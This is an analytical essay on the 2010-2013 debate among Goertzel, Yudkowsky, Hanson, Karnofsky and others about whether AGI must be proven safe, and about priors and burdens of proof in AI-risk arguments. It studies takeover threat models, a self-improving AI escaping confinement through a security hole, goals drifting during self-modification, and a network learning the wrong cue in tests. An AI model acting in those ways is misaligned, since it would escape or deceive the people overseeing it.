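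### What Yudkowsky had asked for

When the sceptic asked who had proposed a formal proof before any test run, one supporter looked in the Institute's long document on Friendly AI, presumably Yudkowsky's treatise. The supporter found nothing specific there and wondered whether the idea had come from elsewhere, but still thought it followed from the argument. If nobody may run the machine until they know it is safe, they have to find out without running it, and the supporter could think of no way to do that except a rigorous proof.

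The treatise is demanding in a different way. In a table of assumptions for careful designers, Yudkowsky wrote "Get it right the first time" and called for "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first version to pass the human level. He thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make errors, so he wanted a design that could survive them. He compared the designer's caution to that of an engineer building a toll bridge, who assumes that ten times as many people as expected will cross it, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Someone cautiously forecasting the bridge's revenue would instead assume half as many people as expected. The engineer's assumption leaves a large margin for error, though it does not prove that the bridge will stand.

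His test for whether a design was good enough compared risks. A Friendly AI should be less likely to go wrong than a human mind copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence. If it did not plainly meet that standard, the risk its builders could remove by waiting had to be small compared with the risk of a planetary disaster in the meantime, from causes such as military nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI. A machine with a real chance of killing everyone could therefore pass the test if waiting was even more dangerous.

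Yudkowsky also discussed Eurisko, a self-improving program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had already written and run. It could discover new rules of thumb and improve the ones it had. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real but tiny risk by switching it on, because nobody had run a system of that kind before and its only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. He compared this with the fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists supposedly put the odds at three in a million before the first test, and some of them later wrote a paper showing by calculation that it could not happen. Yudkowsky was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from Eurisko at all.

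He recommended an easy precaution for every self-improving program, including primitive ones. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day should stop improving and call its programmers once it has made 50,000 that nobody has checked. If it reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. He admitted that this would miss a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements, but he thought it would give even a project that took few other precautions some chance of surviving a hard takeoff. He would have had no reason to design this counter if he had believed that nobody should run such a program without a proof.

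By 2010 the Institute was asking for something closer to mathematical proof. Citing his 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for the idea of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody could guarantee the final outcome of a machine's actions, but that its builders might be able to guarantee what it was trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its code could not establish that it would win, but might reveal that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They thought strong guarantees about a machine's motives might be possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic. Such guarantees were important because a self-improving machine might have to change its code a million times without a single catastrophic mistake.

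The arithmetic behind this concern is simple. If each change has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the machine's goals, the probability that at least one of *n* changes does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is one in a million and the machine makes a million changes, the chance of disaster is about 63 per cent. After a billion changes, disaster is practically certain. Keeping the total risk over a billion changes to 1 per cent would require *p* to be about one in a hundred billion, and nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching a machine modify itself and counting the failures. This is a good reason to want an argument about the code. But the formula assumes that the failures are independent and that neither the programmers nor the machine ever catches a bad change in time. Yudkowsky's counter was supposed to help them catch such changes.

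Yudkowsky gave his clearest statement of the standard three years after the dispute, at a meeting where he and Muehlhauser defended their approach before Karnofsky and two sceptical researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky wanted a theorem-prover in place of statistical tests. Yudkowsky replied that he would happily accept a 99.999 per cent chance that a superintelligence would work, but he did not believe statistical testing could reach even 90 per cent. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case something fails.

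The commenters who demanded complete certainty from Goertzel were therefore asking for more than Yudkowsky did. Goertzel described the Institute's position more fairly than they did, since he had allowed for something "closely analogous" to a proof. Even so, Yudkowsky's figure of 99.999 per cent was much closer to the commenters' demand than to anything Goertzel could offer for OpenCog.

### Could anyone have supplied a proof?

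Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to a physical machine only if certain assumptions about the world are true. In the post that IEET republished, he suggested that a provably safe AGI might be one whose safety followed from mathematics and assumptions that some responsible party believed reasonable. He then asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself. The 2010 dispute had no judge, so even a builder with a proof could not have known whose approval would settle it.

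He also argued that any proof about a real computer would rest on the laws of physics, and that people's understanding of those laws sometimes changes radically. This is his weakest objection, because any new physics would have to agree with the old about how ordinary computer chips behave, just as Einstein's theory of gravity agrees closely with Newton's about bridges. A revision could matter more to a proof about the effects of a machine's actions on the world, but the Institute had already said it could not guarantee those. The objection has some force if a superintelligence could exploit physical effects in its own hardware that its designers did not know about.

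Goertzel's argument about the meaning of Friendliness was stronger. A proof might show that a machine with a certain design would always pursue some precisely stated goal *G*. This would be useful only if *G* captured what people mean by safety, and Goertzel thought nobody knew how to state that mathematically. Yudkowsky had proposed "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", under which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel considered this a great idea for science fiction but "incredibly infeasible" in practice. He admitted that his own alternative was neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalized.

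Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed that human values are extremely complicated. They suggested that an AI might learn them by observing people, asking questions or even scanning brains, so that programmers would not have to write a fixed list. The builders would still have to prove that the machine would learn the right values this way, which would require a precise definition of "the right values". A goal that only ruled out killing everybody might be easier to define, but a machine could satisfy it by keeping people alive in conditions that none of them would accept.

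Goertzel's remaining objection was that he strongly suspected any AGI able to run on a realistic computer would need "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability", citing both neuroscience and his own design work. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. As far as he knew, it was still closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

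The Deep Blue example answers part of this objection. Nobody can predict every move of a program that plays chess better than they do, but they can still know that its goal is to win, because its programmers put that goal where others can find it. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Sotala, describes OpenCog, by contrast, as a big, messy system whose many processes might combine in ways that nobody anticipated. An inspector would have no obvious place to look for such a system's goal.

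If the Institute was right, someone might prove something useful about a machine designed with such proofs in mind, but Goertzel could not have proved the same thing about OpenCog. He would have had to abandon his design and start again. Yudkowsky more or less said so at the 2013 meeting, where he argued that developers might be able to reuse individual pieces of an existing AI but probably couldn't add a Friendly design on top of the whole. Steinhardt disagreed. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project they could introduce it.

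Amodei asked about a vision system that had learned to recognize objects by statistical methods and whose workings nobody fully understood. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a system into a Friendly AI if its learning method was well understood and it only supplied information. He was much more worried about any component that decided how the machine would rewrite itself. Builders would therefore need their strongest guarantees for only part of the machine. This would not have helped Goertzel much, since he expected intelligence and values to develop together throughout the system.

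Even a finished proof could be wrong. One participant in the 2010 thread thought that nobody had proved anything about a system nearly as complex as an AGI, and that the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. A research assistant in cryptography, commenting on Fox and Sotala's post, recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Suppose a proof shows that a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the proof is mistaken. Most of the remaining danger then comes from the possible mistake, so a stronger theorem would barely reduce the danger.

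### A standard that nobody can meet

If Goertzel was right that nobody could prove AGI safe, requiring a proof before anyone built it would amount to a ban on AGI. One of his critics in the *Ben Goertzel* thread accepted this, arguing that someone who thinks a proof of friendliness is probably impossible should not work on AGI at all. The critic also suspected Goertzel of looking for a way to justify his own work.

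This is consistent, but anyone who wants a ban should argue for one. They need to show that the danger outweighs what people would lose without AGI, and that a ban would not simply leave the work to less scrupulous builders. A demand for proof can hide these questions by making it seem that the builder has merely failed to meet a requirement. If a town required restaurant owners to prove that no customer would ever fall ill, it would have no restaurants, and its council would never have had to justify banning them.

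The Institute did not want AGI banned. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had suggested restricting such technologies worldwide, by saying that a well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They also thought that these benefits, and the advantage AI would give its owners, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. An impossible standard of proof was therefore no use to them. A supporter of a ban could accept everything Goertzel said about proofs, but the Institute needed him to be wrong, or at least needed a less demanding guarantee to be achievable.

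One participant in the thread distinguished between a plan that is certain to turn out well if it succeeds but has almost no chance of succeeding, and a plan that may succeed and may turn out well. The participant was baffled that the Institute's supporters paid so little attention to the second kind. The reply was that safe designs are too small a target to hit without a proof. If so, a nearly hopeless search for a proof might still be the best plan available, but showing this would require a separate argument about the size of the target.

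### Studying early machines

In the IEET post, Goertzel proposed starting with machines of limited intelligence, such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video-game characters, and robot maids and butlers. Researchers would study these machines' thinking and ethics and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing the work because of the risks, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technology under control. He argued that humanity would at least be choosing with far better knowledge than anyone had in 2010.

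The plan assumes that the early machines are safe to study. Goertzel saw that a believer in the Scary Idea would reject it because one of those machines might go through a hard takeoff during the research. He answered that he did not believe the Scary Idea and, as he had said earlier in the post, expected progress to be gradual. But he could not rely on that expectation to answer people who disagreed with him, and promising to run the experiments could not settle whether they were too dangerous to run.

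The objection is more serious for some machines than for others. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2001 that any given commercial AI of the time was unlikely to threaten humanity. He recommended that companies whose projects might one day exceed human intelligence keep the structure of their safety features one step ahead of the machine's development. He also warned that the point at which a takeoff becomes possible depends on a machine's computing power and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about being good. On that view, a robot butler that talks like a person but cannot program is fairly safe to study, while a less impressive program that constantly rewrites itself might not be.

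Success in the experiments would also have been limited evidence that a superintelligence was safe. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that he would trust a thousand successful trials if the next one came from the same barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1/1,002 if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand and the trials are independent. But a superintelligence would not come from the same barrel as the toddlers. It could do things that they could not, and they might have behaved well only because they were too weak to do harm.

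The experiments could still be worth doing, because they might show that some way of teaching values fails even in a toddler-level AI. That would be a strong reason not to try it on anything cleverer. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected researchers to find it easier to learn how to reduce the risks as they got closer to advanced AI, which is fairly similar to Goertzel's view. They disagreed with him more about how much a machine's good behaviour would prove.

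Goertzel's plan is weakest at its last step, when humanity has to decide what to do. He listed a pause as one option, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If he was right, researchers might discover that the next machine was too dangerous to build and be unable to stop anyone from building it.

A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread suggested a compromise. Builders would make a few dozen AGIs somewhat cleverer than nearly all humans, keep them confined, and have them work on a design for a Friendly AI and a proof that it was safe. People would check the proof before building anything from the design. The builders would not give the AGIs control of electronics factories or assembly robots, and until the proof was checked, they would not let any AGI implement its own improvements. The reader thought this plan was safer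 than refusing to build any AGI without a proof, because it had a better chance of staying ahead of reckless competitors. Others asked how anyone would limit the machines' intelligence, and what would happen if one found a security hole and began to modify itself.

### Rigour and speed

Other participants also looked for a standard between hope and proof. One described a continuum from building an AI and hoping for the best to waiting for a formal proof. This participant doubted that a complete proof was feasible but wanted researchers to move towards one, because AI researchers usually published everything and took no precautions.

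The same participant explained why competition would make this difficult. A self-improving AI would repeatedly design a successor, check that it had the same values, and hand over control. The longer it spent checking, the fewer errors it would miss. An AI with no competitors could take its time, but if several were improving themselves at once, the least cautious would win. Another reader concluded that, in general, risk follows a U-shaped curve as rigour increases, because a project can cause a disaster itself if it isn't rigorous enough, or let somebody less rigorous finish first if it is too rigorous. This reader complained that the arguments for the Institute's approach had completely ignored the time it would take.

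Some invented figures show how the curve works. Suppose a project's chance of having a safe design rises from 20 to 80 per cent over three extra years of work, and any rival who finishes first causes a disaster. The last two columns give the chance that the project finishes first with a safe design.

| Extra years of work | Chance the design is safe | If a rival has a 30% chance of finishing each year | If a rival has a 5% chance of finishing each year |
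|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 48% |
| 2 | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 27% | 69% |

If its rivals are fast, the project should stop safety work after about a year, when its design has no better than an even chance of being safe, but if they are slow, it should continue for at least three years. Nobody in 2010 knew whether their rivals were fast or slow. One participant observed that caution makes a project's AGI more likely to be friendly but less likely to be the first, and that nobody had a good estimate of how large either effect was.

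The argument for speed also assumes, as the Scary Idea's defenders did, that careless AGI is very dangerous, because otherwise a careless rival would be no reason to hurry. Goertzel therefore could not use the argument against the Institute while rejecting the Scary Idea. The argument also would not justify going ahead with OpenCog, because someone who accepted that premise might see OpenCog as the careless rival.

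Fox and Sotala, whose views were much closer to the Institute's, also made this argument. They described the Institute's plan as developing a perfect theory and then turning it into a working AGI before anyone else did. They agreed that the Institute led the world in the theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to build an AGI first. They thought a team willing to use any imperfect method that worked would have a decisive lead. They therefore wanted safety measures for the messy systems that other people were likely to build.

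They compared a 10 per cent chance of complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of a method that was only 40 per cent safe. Multiplying the figures gives the first strategy a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and the second 16 per cent. They conceded that if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, the Institute should pursue the pure theory, however unlikely it was to succeed. But they did not think anyone knew this, and they remarked that an intuitive estimate of 99 per cent really means about 70 per cent.

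Yudkowsky replied in the comments that they had misdescribed his aims. He said that Friendly AI was not "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept", and gave the argument about a billion modifications as an example of what it involved. He said he had seen many proposals whose inventors thought they might have a 40 per cent chance of working, when he was sure they had no chance. In his view, only people who held themselves to a higher standard would examine a design closely enough to discover that it was hopeless.

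If he was right about the 40 per cent methods, the 16 per cent falls to zero and searching for a theory is the better choice. On these figures, it is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that he was right. But Fox and Sotala wanted people to work on both the theory and these methods. Even a perfect theory would need other safeguards, because programmers would have to make compromises when they turned it into a machine.

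Another commenter asked what the backup plan was if a proof was wrong. Gwern, a regular on the site, recommended several layers of security, so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. Someone objected that a superhuman machine would find a single weakness that defeated them all. Gwern thought this objection assumed the machine had magical powers, and pointed out that an extra layer adds some safety unless all the layers fail together. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, because they might reveal that a design was unsafe while the builders could still abandon it. He objected to builders who would fix whatever had set off an alarm and then declare the machine safe again.

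## Can a prior probability decide who has to show what?

Nobody in 2010 could examine a finished AGI, so people on both sides relied heavily on what had seemed likely to them before the argument began. Such a prior can act as a burden of proof without anyone noticing. Someone who starts out thinking that a hard takeoff is very improbable will want strong evidence before believing in one, and may conclude that the other side has argued badly when the two only started with different priors.

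### How a prior sets the standard of proof

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large this effect can be. It is simplest in terms of odds, so that a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9. If *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is some new evidence, then

odds of *H* after *D* = odds of *H* before *D* × P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | not *H*)

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. If it equals 10, the evidence is ten times as likely if *H* is true as if *H* is false.

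Some realistic starting points come from a late 2008 debate about hard takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson gave a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent. Suppose two people start at exactly 1 and 10 per cent, and both then see evidence with a strength of 10.

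| Starting probability | Odds before | Odds after | Final probability | Strength of evidence needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% | 891 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% | 81 |

If one person starts out giving a sudden takeoff a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent, they can see the same evidence, agree about how strong it is, and still disagree about the conclusion. The second may now think a sudden takeoff more likely than not while the first still thinks it improbable. To become 90 per cent confident, the first needs evidence eleven times as strong as the second does. Neither has reasoned badly, so they can make progress only by asking where their starting probabilities came from.

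A low prior like Hanson's can also easily look like indifference. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), one of the posts in the debate, Hanson explained that his figure was the chance that an AI would suddenly take over the world and then kill or enslave everyone, and he added that even a 1 per cent risk of this was serious. Like Goertzel, he therefore accepted the weaker claim about AGI but rejected the Scary Idea.

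### Random minds and lottery tickets

The premise about random minds that Goertzel listed in the post IEET republished is a claim about priors. If most possible minds would not be friendly to people, and counting minds is the right way to set a prior, then anyone who expects an AGI to be safe needs special evidence for that claim.

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind such priors with a story about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man about his chances, and he said they were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. He gave winning and losing equal weight, even though one combination would win and millions would lose. A person needs almost no information to say "You won't win", although it sounds like a confident forecast. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* calls such a statement an antiprediction. Another example is that aliens will not have a sense of humour.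 This means only that alien minds lie outside one small region of the possible minds, but it sounds like a detailed claim about aliens because every mind that people know well has a sense of humour.

The same reasoning about an AGI's values can produce tiny probabilities. Suppose a machine cares about people only if twenty independent yes-or-no features of its design all come out right, and each has a 50% chance of coming out right. The chance that it cares about people is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

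But a lottery machine draws every combination with the same probability because somebody built it to do so, and engineers do not choose designs that way. If *wᵢ* is the probability that the builders end up with design *i*, then

P(safe) = the sum of *wᵢ* over all the safe designs

Suppose only ten of a million possible designs are safe. If the builders are equally likely to choose any of them, the chance of a safe machine is one in 100,000. If they are 100,000 times as likely to choose any particular safe design as any particular unsafe one, the chance is about 50 per cent. The number of safe designs is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine how likely a safe machine is. One reader who replied to Kruel in 2010 saw this, and asked whether anyone had an argument that a random mind would be unfriendly if "random" meant weighted by frequency.

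Karnofsky (2012) later gave a reason to think that builders would favour safe designs. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he observed that programmers often count a program as intelligent only when it does what they consider good. He had the impression that IBM could judge the intelligence of Watson, its quiz-playing computer, only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and that Apple could judge its assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought friendliness might therefore end up "naturally and subtly baked in" to a successful AGI.

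Such testing would make it much more likely that a machine behaves well in tests, but not necessarily that it has the right goals. PJ, who had given Kruel a short version of the Institute's argument, mentioned a neural network that was supposedly trained to recognize camouflaged tanks but learned to tell what time of day the photographs were taken. Whether or not this happened, it illustrates the difficulty. Many different goals can lead to the same test answers, and a builder who selects for those answers will favour all of those goals.

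Yudkowsky's own case did not depend on treating the outcome as a random draw. Near the end of the debate with Hanson, he described the "default case" of a hard takeoff as an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights. The AI improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift in the process. Eventually it becomes clever enough to improve itself without further drift, and it keeps whatever values it has at that point. This is a claim about how researchers work and what happens when a program rewrites itself. People could look for evidence about both, but anyone who argues this way cannot use the one-in-a-million figure, which came from treating the outcome as a random draw.

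The choice of weights matters just as much for the speed of a takeoff. Yudkowsky noted that a week is about 10¹⁵ steps for a 2-gigahertz processor and a century is about 10¹⁹. This is a narrow band in powers of ten, so he expected a takeoff to last either less than a week or more than a century, though he admitted that the argument was "pretty naive". If someone knows only that a takeoff will last between a second and a century, and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in time, the chance that it takes less than a week is about 61 per cent. If they give equal weight to each day instead, the chance is about 1 in 5,200. Both methods try to express ignorance, and nothing about AI favours either until somebody says how a takeoff would work. Hanson was unimpressed by this kind of talk and compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing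 how vast the universe is.

### Privileging the hypothesis

A related complaint about priors concerns which hypotheses people discuss at all. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a murder with hardly any clues in a town of a million people. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass, since he could have done it. The detective hasn't accused Snodgrass, but still needs a reason to pick one name out of a million, and has none. Yudkowsky called this "privileging the hypothesis". If three detectives each name a personal enemy, and a witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, the police may arrest the only one of the three suspects with brown hair and forget about everyone else in town.

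He measured the missing evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only about four more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to get a shortlist. On this view, people must argue for an idea even if they only want others to consider it. This is stricter than Walton's rules for ordinary conversation, which at first require only that a proposal be useful.

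On Less Wrong in 2010, each side accused the other of privileging a hypothesis. A critic of the Scary Idea complained that the Institute's supporters had singled out the danger of too little caution without evidence that it was greater than the danger of losing the race to a careless rival. A supporter replied that the critic had it backwards, because expecting a superintelligence to pursue humanity's particular values would be privileging a hypothesis, and the Scary Idea claimed only that something else would most likely happen.

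Someone else quoted Goertzel's wording and pointed out that there was "a lot of wiggle room" between a machine that does not pursue human values and the end of the human race. The supporter conceded that this was not what Goertzel had meant by the Scary Idea. The concession is important because the reply had divided the future into only two parts, as the lottery player did. Machines that share human values may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but we can't infer from that how often people would survive the others.

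Karnofsky counted this among the open questions in 2012. He pointed out that humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes, do not value their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, yet haven't managed it. He could also imagine people preferring to trade honestly with mosquitoes if that were possible. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, stressed that people are easy to kill, since anyone will die after a few minutes without air or a few days without water. The mosquito comparison is only partly reassuring. Mosquitoes survive largely because people have no easy way to exterminate them, and a superintelligence might have an easy way to exterminate people.

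A fair accusation of privileging a hypothesis is a good reason to stop listening. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, allowed that people may reasonably stop talking to someone who starts with an improbable idea and offers no positive evidence for it. But each side in 2010 thought the other was doing this, so applying the rule could have ended the discussion without settling who was right.

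### Outside and inside views

The main target of that essay was a different way of cutting an argument short. People take an outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and an inside view when they work from the details of the case in front of them. In one experiment Yudkowsky described, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They actually finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In another, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people without such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

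Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, applied the method to the whole of history. He counted perhaps four times when growth suddenly became much faster: with the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by the intervals between them, he thought another was perhaps already due and might cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article explaining the theory, he conceded that it is less reliable and less testable than a theory in physics.

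Hanson therefore had no objection to very rapid change. He doubted that a single AI in somebody's basement would take over the world, because the advantage of being first had shrunk with each transition. Britain began the industrial revolution, for example, but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. He suggested that people had become better at sharing discoveries and more dependent on one another, which made it harder for any small group to displace the rest.

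In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson added the case of Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones, and use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project seemed like an ideal case of tools improving tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few great ones.

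If this record is the right starting point, Yudkowsky has to prove an exception to it. Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition would be different, though he also told them to keep an open mind. Early in the debate he wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky "to show us" how his analysis led to a single, suddenly superpowerful AI. By December 2008, almost two years before Goertzel made a similar complaint, Hanson was complaining that when people asked him to return to the core of the argument, "there's just not much there".

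Yudkowsky thought that track records were useful only while the same causes remained at work. A teacher can predict when a student will hand in an essay from when the last few arrived, and engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before they launch it. For something really new, he recommended the "weak inside view", which means working out the causes and drawing rough conclusions only where the reasons strongly favor one side. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produce that trend, so if minds that run a million times faster replace them, progress should speed up, though he did not claim to know by how much.

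On this view, Hanson has to show that whatever limited the winners of earlier transitions would also limit a machine that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the historical pattern stopped, and Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half. This is a fair answer, but it makes the pattern a rather weak reason to dismiss an argument about causes.

The choice of comparison is also open to dispute, like the weighting of possible minds. A Less Wrong user had compared belief in a coming intelligence explosion to other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never been right. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which anyone who had expected things to go on as before would look foolish.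 One person who replied to Kruel used an outside view to support hard takeoff, arguing that inventions tend to improve dramatically once somebody has a working prototype.

Hanson's four transitions are also a very small sample. Even if none of them had let a small group take over, Laplace's rule of succession would still give a probability of 1/6, or about 17 per cent, that the next one would. This is far above Hanson's 1 per cent, so most of his confidence must have come from somewhere else. He could point to the many ordinary innovations that never let anyone take over the world, but he would then have to argue that a self-improving AI resembles an ordinary innovation, which Yudkowsky denied.

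In the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson objected that he had never tried to stop anyone from arguing and had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop arguments, but thought he had done so in the 2008 post. Hanson then asked for the track record of people who had used concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" to make forecasts. That was reasonable, because untested concepts may turn out to be the right ones, but people who rely on them can't expect others to share their confidence on the basis of those concepts alone.

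### One chain or several routes

People can also agree about each step of an argument and misjudge the whole of it. If a conclusion needs four independent premises, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities:

- At 0.9 each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.
- At 0.5 each, it is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

To be 90 per cent confident that four independent premises are all true, a person must be about 97 per cent confident of each. Treating Goertzel's four premises this way would be unfair, since two of them only support another. When premises support one another, the probabilities to multiply are those of each premise given the ones before it, and their product can be much larger.

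Karnofsky made the best-known objection of this type. He wrote in 2012 that the Institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance", meaning that many separate things had to be true at once. It assumed a sudden jump to general intelligence, for which he had seen no public argument. If specialized programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness from 2012 would be useless. In his earlier conversation with Tallinn, he had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

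That figure concerns the usefulness of the Institute's theory and does not mean that AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. In the same post, Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built an all-powerful AGI to pursue a Friendly goal, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent. He was more hopeful than the Institute mainly because he expected programmers to build "tools", which work out answers and display them as Google Maps does, rather than "agents", which act on their answers. Muehlhauser replied that tools had their own dangers, and that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

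The Institute's supporters also answered that disaster could come about in several ways, any one of which would be enough. If there are *n* independent routes with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If any one of three independent routes is enough to produce an outcome, and each has a 30 per cent chance, the outcome has about a 66 per cent chance. That is the same as the chance that four independent premises are all true when each is 90 per cent likely. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* gives three arguments for a hard takeoff that are supposed to combine like the three routes. First, computers might take over the research that makes computers faster. Second, human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful, so a small improvement in design might produce a large gain in power. Third,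 human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzee brains, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. A commenter objected to the point about size that bottlenose dolphins' brains are about as large as human brains but not nearly as powerful.

However, these routes are not fully independent. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011), a post on Less Wrong, illustrates the problem with Mary, who might go to the supermarket because she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Any of these reasons is enough, but she will buy nothing unless she has money and the shop is open. Similarly, every route to disaster by hard takeoff requires a machine that can improve itself explosively. If the chance of such a machine is 50 per cent, and each of the three routes has a 30 per cent chance once it exists, the total chance of disaster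 falls from 66 to 33 per cent.

Describing a risk as a chain of conditions or as a set of routes does not change how likely it is. One commenter on the post pointed out that logicians can rewrite any such claim in either form. Karnofsky had made a similar admission to Tallinn in 2011, saying that any prediction could be made to sound as if it depended on indefinitely many conditions. Another commenter told the post's writer that the post had shown only that the risk might be small, and that critics still had to say which conditions were doubtful and why. Critics who call the scenario conjunctive therefore have to name the conditions they doubt, and supporters who call it disjunctive have to show that their routes don't all depend on the same doubtful condition.

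Muehlhauser tried to remove the most disputed assumption by arguing that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a hard takeoff. Machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, and they would not necessarily do what people liked. If the hardware was ready long before the software, the world might go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as somebody could copy the program. This argument needs fewer assumptions, but it also establishes less. It gives good reason for concern but falls well short of showing that extinction is highly likely. Karnofsky accepted that his objection had less force against an institute with such a broad mission, but added that this breadth made it more important for the Institute to show that it was exceptionally good at its work.

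Goertzel had predicted a result of this kind when he told Kruel that a formal analysis would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. For example, suppose that disaster requires four independent conditions, and that the probability of each could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with all values equally likely. The product could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.66, and its average is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Someone who accepted these figures would have to reject the Scary Idea but could hardly feel safe.

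### Making either hypothesis the default

In 2017 Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, described a way of avoiding all this uncertainty by giving the other side the whole burden of proof. He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who do this, after Karl Popper, the philosopher who emphasized that scientific theories must be open to refutation. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström described vulgopopperians as finding a similar asymmetry in every dispute, always in favour of the hypothesis they already prefer.

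His example was whether people could build a superintelligence by 2100. One hypothesis was that this was too hard, except perhaps by extreme luck, and the other was that it was within reach if technological progress continued. He said that two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, treated a workable design for a superintelligence like a black swan, assuming it was out of reach until somebody built one and dismissing opposing arguments as showing a "mere logical possibility".

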